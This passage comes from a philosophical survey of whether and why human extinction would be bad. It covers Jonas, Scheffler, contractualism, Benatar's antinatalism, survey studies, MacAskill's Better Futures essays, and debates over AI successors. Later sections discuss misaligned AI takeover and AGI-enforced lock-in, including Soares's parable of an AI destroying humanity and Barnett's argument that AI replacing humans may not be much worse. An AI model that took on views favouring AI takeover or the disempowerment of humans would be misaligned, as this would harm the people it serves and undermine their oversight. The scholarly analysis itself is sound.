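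In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He based this on a duty to the idea of humanity itself, since humans are the beings who can take responsibility for anything, and not on the rights of future people, who have none until they exist. He wanted the duty to hold regardless of what people happen to care about. His model was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges the adults nearby to care for it whether or not they feel affection for it. He concluded that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, even for the sake of a great improvement.

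Jonas's example shows that a baby who exists has a claim on us, but he also needs to show that there must always be babies. He tried to do this by arguing that nature contains purposes and that having purposes is good in itself, a claim many philosophers reject.

### A few generations or a million years

Parfit's timescale was a billion years, and it isn't clear that people's attachments extend that far. Scheffler himself raises the problem with a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the breakup is billions of years away. Scheffler accepts that people don't need humanity to be immortal, only to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths. He suspects that people don't know how to fit billions of years into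 their thinking about what matters.

Johnston concludes that if people need a human future only to keep their own lives meaningful, a few generations may be enough. On this view, they could accept horrible global warming so long as it came after that.

A possible reply is that if people in 2026 need there to be people in 2126, then people in 2126 will need there to be people in 2226. Anyone who wants their successors to have worthwhile lives should therefore want those successors to have successors. This reasoning has no natural stopping point, but it relies on caring about later people for their own sake as well as for what they do for us. It also has an awkward consequence, because humanity will end some day and the last generation will have nobody to depend on. Johnston wonders whether the human future is a kind of Ponzi scheme, in which the value of our lives always depends on the well-being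 of later generations.

Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to delay extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If he is right, the strongest reasons for humanity to survive into its millionth year will come from the people alive around then, and our own attachments add little to those reasons.

Frick and Jonas can more easily explain why humanity should last a long time. If humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, the reason to preserve it still applies after three generations. It is harder to say whether that reason grows with time. People who restore a cathedral want it to stand for centuries, but few would say that standing for two thousand years is exactly twice as good as standing for one thousand. Humanity's final value is therefore a reason to want a very long future, but it doesn't establish how much better an even longer one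 would be.

### How strong a duty

Meijers and Wolters think Scheffler's reasons are relatively trivial and easily outweighed. They compare them to the non-moral reasons people in rich countries may have to reduce global poverty, which matter little beside the wrongness of poverty itself. They also suggest how Scheffler's account could support a duty. If justice requires us to protect other people's ability to live by their own idea of a good life, and that ability depends on humanity having a future, then we owe it to people alive today to protect that future.

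Scheffler uses a choice between two options to test how much people would give up for humanity to survive. In one, you die sooner and humanity survives for a long time. In the other, everyone else dies at once and you live out your years alone. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but he admits that this is mostly because life alone would seem worthless. In Niko Kolodny's variant, you would not be alone, because humanity would last exactly as long as you do. The number of years you would give up in that case is a better measure of how much you value humanity's survival, and people may well give very different answers.

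None of these reasons multiplies the value of survival by the number of future lives, so they avoid the charge of fanaticism but provide a weaker case for spending heavily on tiny reductions in risk. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible, though not astronomically so, might pay a great deal to halve a 1 percent risk and nothing to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence is much stricter, but it is hard to apply. Almost any large decision, including a decision to do nothing, may change the risk of extinction slightly. If the ban covers every such change, it rules out all the options, and if it covers only serious risks, someone must decide how large a risk must be to count as serious.

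### Would non-human descendants do?

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that humans are about to disappear and a new species of non-human persons will suddenly replace them. If this restored our confidence in what we do, it would seem that we care about the survival of persons rather than of humans. Or we may care mainly about the survival of our values, in which case the survival of humans who had lost those values would not restore our confidence. Scheffler thinks both the values and the humans matter. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that people would find this as good as the survival of humans.

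In a blog post on Scheffler's later book, Crocker (2021) argues that, for Scheffler's own reasons, we would and should care about those who come after us even if their causal connection to us were very unfamiliar. This seems right, at least for reasons of interest. For example, a mathematician who hopes that others will build on her proof may not mind whether they are human.

On Frick's view, the answer depends on what has final value. If it is a set of capacities, any successors who reason morally and make art could have value of the same kind, and AI successors would raise the same question. But a replacement, however good, does not satisfy a wish to preserve a particular valuable thing. Frick leaves open what humanity's survival consists in. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that people seem to think of humanity as something like a corporate entity, separate from the humans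 who make it up at any one time. A company can replace all its staff over fifty years and still be the same company, but it doesn't survive if it closes and a rival moves into the building. By that standard, descendants who changed gradually while carrying on human projects would continue humanity, and Scheffler's sudden new species would not.

A future of biological humans could also fall short of what people want. Johnston describes one where Mafia-like families fight each other across the galaxy, and he doubts that it would sustain the point of what people do now.

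## The view that extinction need not be a loss

Scheffler, Frick and Jonas disagree about why humanity should last, but each thinks its end would be a loss over and above the deaths. Several philosophers deny this. They agree that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be terrible for the people who died, but they don't think the absence of people afterwards would make the war any worse, and some think that absence would be an improvement.

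Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts these positions by separating Going Extinct, the process in which people die or stop having children, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, a person may dread a painful death without minding that she will no longer exist. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, the state is bad as well. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than humanity's continued existence.

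Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week, and each death makes it worse. When the last person dies, its badness levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view, and falls on a pro-extinctionist view.

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still wants strong measures against extinction because no catastrophe could kill more people. An extinction catastrophe might also cause a kind of despair that smaller disasters don't, since nobody could take comfort in knowing that humanity would survive. In practice, equivalence theorists and followers of Parfit will often support the same measures. They disagree about how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose 99 percent, and about extinction that harms nobody.

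They also disagree about which reasons count. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, lists several possible reasons to prevent extinction, including the interests of the final generation and the loss of cultural artefacts that may be worth preserving for their own sake. An equivalence theorist can accept the first reason but not the second, because on this view a museum's decay is no loss when nobody is left to visit it.

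### Who could complain

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. Under this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle because of what it would do to them, but not merely because the world would contain less value.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people who exist, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. She argues that people who never exist cannot object to anything, and that although the end of civilization may leave the universe poorer, that alone burdens nobody. If a living person would grieve over it, her grief counts as a harm to her. Finneron-Burns concludes that if a principle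 allowed extinction without any unwanted effect on people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

Her conclusion is about whether extinction would be wrong. Scanlon's theory covers what people owe to each other, so a contractualist could accept her argument and still think the end of humanity would be a great pity.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue against the premise that merely possible people have no claim to exist. They draw on an idea from Parfit's late work, that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for her than never existing. If so, they argue, contractualism itself allows merely possible people to have a claim to a good life.

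This reply may imply, implausibly, that couples ought to have children. If possible people have claims, a couple who decide not to have a child face a complaint from someone who loses a whole life, while the couple would lose sleep, money and freedom by having the child. Contractualists usually compare complaints one at a time, and the couple's might well be the weaker. The claim could be too weak to oblige a couple to have a child and still matter when trillions of people share it, but contractualists usually refuse to add up small claims.

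The Non-Identity Problem is a more serious difficulty. A 2020 New Statesman article on climate protest remarks that it is hard to explain what would be wrong with leaving future generations a burning, exhausted world. Like Clare's child, most people born into that world would not otherwise have existed, so it is unclear what they could complain about.

A contractualist can answer that anyone who exists may complain of hunger or heat, even if she could not have existed in a better world. That seems reasonable, and people who never exist still have no complaint. But the answer oddly implies that a generation that had damaged the climate would wrong its descendants by leaving them hard but worthwhile lives, and could avoid wronging them by having no descendants.

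### Whether the date matters

Humanity will end at some point, whatever anyone does now. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal perspective it doesn't matter when. Some generation has to be the last, so a delay only changes which people live through the end. He also rejects the idea that human history is a story that needs time to reach its proper conclusion. In his view, people's concern about extinction is local and personal. They want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children, and he considers this wish ordinary and even virtuous.

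Lenman's claim depends on the assumption that it doesn't matter how many people ever live. Someone who thinks good lives add value has an obvious impersonal reason to prefer that humanity end later, since that normally means more good lives. So does someone who cares about scientific knowledge, which takes centuries to build up. Michael Cholbi disputes Lenman's claim on different grounds, arguing that people who think about the future impersonally have at least as much reason to hope humanity continues after their deaths. Handfield, whose view is closer to Lenman's, thinks extinction would be very bad for a significant number of people, but not an impersonal evil that makes the world worse.

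*Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) argues that even someone who counts the happiness of possible people need not oppose every early extinction, because the present generation might sometimes gain more than all later generations would have enjoyed. Measured by total happiness, making up for Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would require each of eight billion people to gain as much as a million good lives contain. The claim is more plausible if the future would have been short anyway, or if the average quality of life matters rather than the total, because a last generation with superb lives could raise the average.

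### Absent pain and absent pleasure

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He concludes that people should stop having children, a position philosophers call antinatalism.

Benatar's best-known argument is an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Applied to everyone, the argument implies that an empty world is better than an inhabited one, and Torres takes Benatar to think that an empty world would be positively good.

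Benatar supports the asymmetry with judgements that many people share. They think a couple have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to create a child who would be happy. They feel sorry for people who suffer in distant places, but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Those judgements have other explanations. Duties not to harm are generally stronger than duties to benefit, and pregnancy and parenthood are a lot to demand of anyone. Benatar also seems to apply two different standards. He says that absent pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it, but he counts absent pain as good even though nobody enjoys the relief. He replies that we can judge the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would have existed, but by those same interests the absence of pleasure looks bad.

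He also accepts that a life of bliss with a single pinprick in it would be worse than never existing. Most people will take this as a sign that a premise is false.

Less extreme views have a related problem. If happy lives add nothing to the value of the world but miserable lives make it worse, then a world with ten billion flourishing people and one miserable person is worse than an empty world. If miserable lives don't count either, creating a child who will only suffer makes nothing worse, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers suggest that happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. This avoids both results, though it isn't clear why happiness should have value only up to that point. The simplest solution is to accept that good lives add some value, which gives us at least some reason to regret an empty world.

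### The harm people do to animals

In *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, an essay in Gulf News, the philosopher Todd May says that humans cause unimaginable suffering to animals through climate change, factory farming, and their spread into wild ecosystems. He does not deny that human lives are good.

May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his 2024 book, gives some figures. Farms in the United States slaughter roughly 130 million pigs, eight billion chickens and 32 million cows a year. Over a lifetime, a typical American eats nearly 22 pigs and 1,560 chickens. (He also says 65 cows, but his annual total works out at about six.)

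May thinks the end of art, science and reasoned wonder would be a loss to the world even with nobody left to notice, so he isn't an equivalence theorist. He asks whether these goods outweigh the harm humans cause. He argues that saving the works of Shakespeare wouldn't be worth sacrificing even one innocent human life. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, few of us would seriously consider saving the paintings instead of several visitors. If art can't justify a few human deaths, it can hardly justify the suffering of billions of animals, unless animals matter far less than people. He tentatively concludes that human extinction might be a tragedy and still make the world better.

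In the Shakespeare example, people's refusal to kill an innocent person for *King Lear* is weak evidence of how valuable the play is, because most people think it wrong to kill an innocent person even to save five others. The Louvre example avoids this problem, but it concerns one museum in a world with many others. Neither example includes the happiness of human lives, which May counts in the later summary.

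Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replied that people can change what they do. It cites Jacy Reese's book *The End of Animal Farming*, which argues that we could end the slaughter of animals within a few hundred years, a very short time in the life of humankind. May now also thinks people can cut back factory farming and deforestation, and he uses the question of extinction to make these tasks feel more urgent. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of his book *Should We Go Extinct?* observes that he leaves the title question unanswered.

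So May's argument depends on how long people go on treating animals this way. If they do so for as long as humanity lasts, a longer future only adds to the harm. If they stop within five centuries, the harm takes up a small part of a long history, though it is still a horror for the animals that live through it. May admits that wild predators kill cruelly, but he thinks nothing in nature compares with what humans do. If he underestimates suffering in the wild, human extinction would leave much of it in place and remove the only species that might one day reduce it.

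### An end that everyone chooses

Parfit and his critics disagree most clearly about an extinction that harms nobody. Torres says the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to see the issue. Sidgwick did not object to one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on particular people, saw nothing bad in everyone freely choosing to be childless, and concluded that nobody has a duty to keep the species going. Finneron-Burns's argument leads to the same conclusion.

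Benatar considers this the only acceptable way for humanity to end. He calls it "dying-extinction" and condemns "killing-extinction". May, too, distinguishes people who exist, who have a great deal to lose by dying, from people who are never conceived, who have no lives to sacrifice.

If everyone died instantly and painlessly in their sleep, without having chosen it, a contractualist could still object that people had lost years of life they wanted. An equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies would struggle to find anything bad about this extinction, which seems a good reason to disagree with Epicurus.

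A voluntary end also seems unlikely to be voluntary for everyone, since small children can't take part in the decision. They would spend their adult lives in a shrinking society and grow old with nobody younger to look after them, so they would have the kind of complaint that contractualists recognize. Benatar acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that it might be justified to create some new people to make the end less miserable for the last people, a plan he calls phased extinction.

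Suppose someone solves these problems and the last people die old and content. Anyone who still thinks this is a great loss can't hold an equivalence view. Parfit saw such a loss in the case of the people who chose to live a thousand years and have no children. A defender of the equivalence view might suspect that anyone who sees a great loss here is still imagining the loneliness and fear that the example leaves out.

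### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people who aren't philosophers judge extinction. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent said extinction would be bad. The researchers then adapted Parfit's comparison, asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. The researchers replaced Parfit's 99 percent with 80 percent because recovery seemed less plausible if 99 percent of people died.

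Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and 100 percent as worst then said which difference was greater. The researchers classed those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent as finding extinction uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each person saw one version of the question. The table gives the percentage of those with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

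| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors reach a very long, very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

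Parfit had predicted that most people would disagree with him, and on the basic version they did. The sterilization version is the closest to a painless end, because nobody dies early. It doubled the share who agreed with him in Britain, but the American increase narrowly missed statistical significance. This version doesn't test a voluntary end, because the catastrophe leaves people unable to have children whether they want them or not.

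The description of a very good future had the largest effect. Participants read that this future would have no war, crime or depression, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some may have been responding to the loss of culture rather than the loss of happy lives, so the result isn't evidence for Bostrom's reasons over Scheffler's.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this, but half of the British participants and about 60 percent of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after reading it. These participants may have thought about the future and decided that it mattered less than the deaths. In both countries, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence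 that Parfit's judgement is not a careless reaction, though careful people can also reason from a false premise.

The method also excludes from the second question anyone who thought it better for everyone to die than for 80 percent to die, as a pro-extinctionist might. On the basic version, 17 percent of the British participants and 34 percent of the Oxford students did not give the expected ranking, for whatever reason.

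A survey can't settle whether Being Extinct is bad, but it can weaken an argument that relies on everyone finding the answer obvious. Neither side can make that argument here, because most people reject Parfit's comparison when they first encounter it, but most accept it when they expect the future to be wonderful.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. They didn't repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 percent, so their results don't test the earlier finding. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said good, and 21 to 27 percent said neither.

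The people who answered "neither" don't fit easily into any of the philosophical positions. Most participants assumed that extinction would involve a great deal of suffering, and an equivalence theorist would call such an extinction very bad. On average, participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one but considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. Even so, when Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

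## Better futures, option value and AI successors

Most people in the surveys agreed with Parfit only when they expected the survivors to have a very good future. But humanity might survive for a million years in a mediocre or terrible future, so improving the future may matter as much as making sure there is one. MacAskill (2025) defends this view in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series of essays from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

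### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future worth roughly nothing, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies the two to estimate the future's expected value.

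Suppose Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 8 percent of the best one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. If instead every surviving civilization reached the best future, the value would rise to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, because 80 percent of 12.5 is also 10.

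The ratio depends heavily on the starting numbers. It is almost 10,000 if Surviving is 99 percent and Flourishing is 1 percent, and one if the two are equal.

These ratios compare two complete solutions that nobody can achieve. For small improvements, starting from 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of Surviving. Work on survival is still better if the same effort gains more than eight times as many points. MacAskill considers this possibility the strongest objection to his view, since it's unclear how anyone today could improve a civilization that may last for millions of years. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

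He also gives two reasons to favour work on flourishing. Most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, but few think about whether a pleasant future could have been far better. And a world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures that safety work saves may be worse than average.

### A narrow target

The low figure for Flourishing needs a defence, because many people would expect a rich and peaceful civilization to be nearly as good as possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are extremely happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

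They then list ways in which such a world could lose most of its possible value without anyone in it noticing. It might stay in one solar system even though billions of galaxies were within reach. It might treat conscious software as property, even if the software enjoyed its work. People might pursue only bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or put effort into those when bliss is all that matters. Each choice is a serious mistake on some moral views and correct on others, so there is often no safe option.

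Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a single flaw could greatly reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, and three quarters of futures have less than 7 percent of that.

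This result comes from multiplying the factors. If a future's value were the average of the factors instead, a typical future would be worth more than half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression, which may spoil everything else. It isn't obvious that civilizations work like this, since a society that bans one great pleasure may keep all the others.

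They also argue that most moral theories are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. Humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these theories a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Other theories limit how much good humanity can add, and a modest utopia might come close to that limit. But if a theory totals the good and the bad separately, with a similar limit on each, one solar system's worth of misery could halve the value of a civilization that spans the reachable universe. A nearly perfect future is easier to reach if the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, but then a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could move the future from worthless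 to nearly perfect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages by comparing gambles, which may put readers off. A future worth 10 percent of the best is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to gamble a common-sense utopia on those terms, and would be more confident in that refusal than in any theory about ceilings. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the world today.

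People can also hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers build them on purpose. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best, since even two people who want only to maximize happiness may disagree about which experiences are happiest. They are more hopeful about trade. People with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a small group of utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of Flourishing from below 1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent.

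### Leaving the choice to people who know more

MacAskill hopes the world will reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He does not want anyone to choose an ideal society now. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and the major decisions would still be open.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open for people who may know more. Bostrom uses it to defend preventing existential catastrophe. He argues that if people today are deeply unsure what is worth aiming for, they should make sure that a wiser humanity exists to find out. The argument is also meant to persuade people who suspect that the future will be bad, because later generations could still decide to end humanity, whereas nobody could reverse its extinction.

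*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in a dystopia are very unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect carefully and end it. Suppose the future has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 20, while extinction is worth zero. If nobody can end a bad future, survival is worth minus 2 on average. If later people ended every bad future before it did much harm, survival would be worth plus 6. But if they managed this in only one bad future out of ten, survival would be worth minus 1.2, so the option would add little.

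In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude that the option value of preventing extinction is small. They expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make now.

Even decent descendants might not use the option to end humanity. Handfield thinks that the longer humanity exists, the more likely it is to face circumstances in which ending sooner would be better on impartial grounds. But people could still have very strong reasons of their own to want the species to continue, which he describes as a possible tragic conflict.

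Later people may also find that someone has already made the choice for them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how lock-in could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A government that dominated the world could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed.

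If rulers no longer aged, another source of change would disappear. The ability to design the next generation's values would remove one more, since a regime has no need to spy on citizens who are certain to support it. A government could achieve all this in stages. If it could secure its position for ten years, it might use that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and then forty.

None of this technology exists yet, and the plan assumes that engineers can give an AI system a complicated goal that it will keep indefinitely. If they can't, this kind of lock-in is less likely, but an AI takeover is more likely.

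The possibility of lock-in weakens the option-value argument for preventing extinction, because people could survive without being able to choose their future. It strengthens MacAskill's case, though, because a good constitution could last as long as a bad one. Someone who cares about option value therefore has reason to prevent early lock-in as well as extinction.

### Suffering in a long future

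A surviving civilization could also create suffering on a much larger scale than today's. People already slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, and Mogensen observes that this may be a bad sign for how people will treat artificial minds they regard mainly as tools. Engineers might design digital workers that never complain, whereas enslaved and disenfranchised people could protest and organize. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. MacAskill mostly sets s-risks aside, but accepts that they may be the top priority under some values.

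People with different values can make threats as well as moral trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Forethought warns that if suffering weighs more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the expected value of survival is positive from many points of view. Powerful future agents will probably value some of the things we value, or things we're indifferent to, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. So if they get what they want, the results should be good more often than bad. This is less reassuring about suffering as a by-product than about suffering that somebody wants, since billions of chickens suffer on farms even though farmers don't want them to.

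How bad the risk looks also depends on how much weight we give the worst outcomes. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that if morality is about producing the best consequences, people should use a decision rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Such rules sometimes recommend hastening extinction.

A simple rule of this kind takes the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. Suppose survival has a 60 percent chance of leading to a happy future worth 1 and a 40 percent chance of a miserable one worth minus 1. The ordinary expected value is plus 0.2. The cautious rule adds 2 times 0.36 to minus 1, which gives minus 0.28, so it ranks survival below a painless extinction worth 0. With these two outcomes, it does so whenever the chance of misery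 exceeds about 29 percent.

Many people will take this as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill people whatever the consequences need not accept his recommendation. But the worry about suffering doesn't depend on unusual decision rules. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, even a small chance of a terrible future may count decisively against a long one. Frick, who thinks we have reason to preserve humanity for its own sake, also concedes that very bad future lives could defeat that reason.

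### A civilization without humans

People who want to delay superintelligence often treat a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, as a catastrophe like an asteroid impact. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this comparison relies on a premise that isn't utilitarian.

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilization, so Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste applies to it directly. But AI systems that killed or disempowered humans might then settle the galaxies. If they had experiences or preferences that matter morally, a utilitarian would have to count them. The loss would then be the difference in value between their civilization and a human one, which might be much smaller than the value of the whole future. Barnett suspects that many advocates of delay want to preserve the human species as such, though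 they present their case as impartial concern for welfare.

Barnett agrees that killing everyone alive would be terrible for them. He points out that each generation dies and another replaces it, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial point of view. He doesn't deny that there could be a utilitarian case for delay, based on evidence that AI successors would lack consciousness, create immense suffering, or pursue worse aims than humans do. But he thinks advocates of delay rarely provide such evidence.

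To show how little most people care about the species, Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone alive gets two brutal years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but mainly because a hundred good years are far better than two terrible ones. A fairer test would give people the same hundred years either way and vary only whether aliens or humans came next.

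An asteroid that killed all humans might not leave this part of the universe empty either. If most other mammals survived, Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50 percent. If none did, it puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at about 50 percent. On these guesses, the chance that it would stay empty is about one in four. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than it first appears. Forethought also accepts Barnett's central point, that calling an AI takeover bad for the long term requires judging that the AI civilization would be worse than a human one.

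### Conscious minds and good aims

One reason to expect a future of AI successors to be worse is that AI systems might not be conscious. If they aren't, and only conscious beings matter, a galaxy full of them has no more value than an empty one. Barnett replies that many people in this debate accept functionalism, roughly the theory that a mind depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. But functionalism implies only that a system performing the right computations would be conscious, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would perform them.

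Another reason to delay is that AI systems might have the wrong goals. Barnett's critics say that each human generation shares genes and culture with the next, so our descendants' values are likely to be much closer to ours than an AI system's would be. Barnett answers that real AI systems won't be arbitrary minds, because developers train them on human data. Because there is so little evidence about their eventual goals, he thinks people should suspend judgement, and he sees no more reason to default to delay than to acceleration.

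Some prominent people in the AI industry would welcome AI successors, or at least tolerate them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. According to a New York Times report, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

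Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about other minds, even those with values nothing like their own, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it soon because they expect the result to be bad by almost anyone's standards. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one probably would not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Most possible minds place no value on diversity, they argue, so whichever one took control first might use every resource for its own ends and prevent any other civilization from developing.

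Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns humanity for fuel, spreads to other stars, and kills the young alien civilizations it finds there. It then fills many galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training. The puppets' speech is extremely complex, but the AI never had feelings and nobody watches the shows.

The parable illustrates what a worthless successor might be like, but not that one is likely. Barnett's appeal to ignorance isn't enough reason to treat the two civilizations as equal either. If a great future is as narrow a target as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, an AI system that acquired its goals by accident would probably miss it. MacAskill estimates that humans will probably miss it too, so the question is how much worse the AI system would do.

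The way an AI system took over would be some evidence of how much it cared about the welfare of others. A civilization with billions of galaxies could leave eight billion people one planet while giving up almost nothing. If the system killed them anyway, for some reason other than self-protection, it must have cared very little about their welfare, and it would be optimistic to expect it to care about anyone else's. A system that took power but left people alive would give less reason for pessimism.

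The dispute depends mainly on how much an unintended AI civilization would be worth compared with a human one. To illustrate, the earlier hypothetical case had a transition risk of 20 percent now and 12 percent after ten years of safety work, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. If a failed transition always leaves AI successors and any other catastrophe leaves nothing, each choice has the expected value shown in the table, as a percentage of the value of a human future.

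| Value of AI successors | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a human future is good | 60 | 75 |
| Worthless | 80 | 87 |
| Half as good as a human future | 90 | 93 |
| Equal to a human future | 100 | 99 |

On these numbers, waiting is better unless AI successors would be worth at least 88 percent as much as humans, so Barnett's argument requires the two to be close to equal in value. But if ten years of work reduced transition risk only from 20 to 19 percent, the threshold for building now would fall to about 16 percent.

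Barnett's argument is aimed at people who say they count only welfare, so those who value humanity for its own sake can reject this calculation without making a mistake. If people who count only welfare expect AI successors to do about as well as humans, waiting does little to improve the long-term future, and the interests of people now alive matter more. Barnett thinks those interests favour building AI sooner.

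## The case for building superintelligence soon

If we count only people now alive, the best time to build superintelligence depends largely on how it would change their chances of living long and well. On that assumption, Bostrom finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking.

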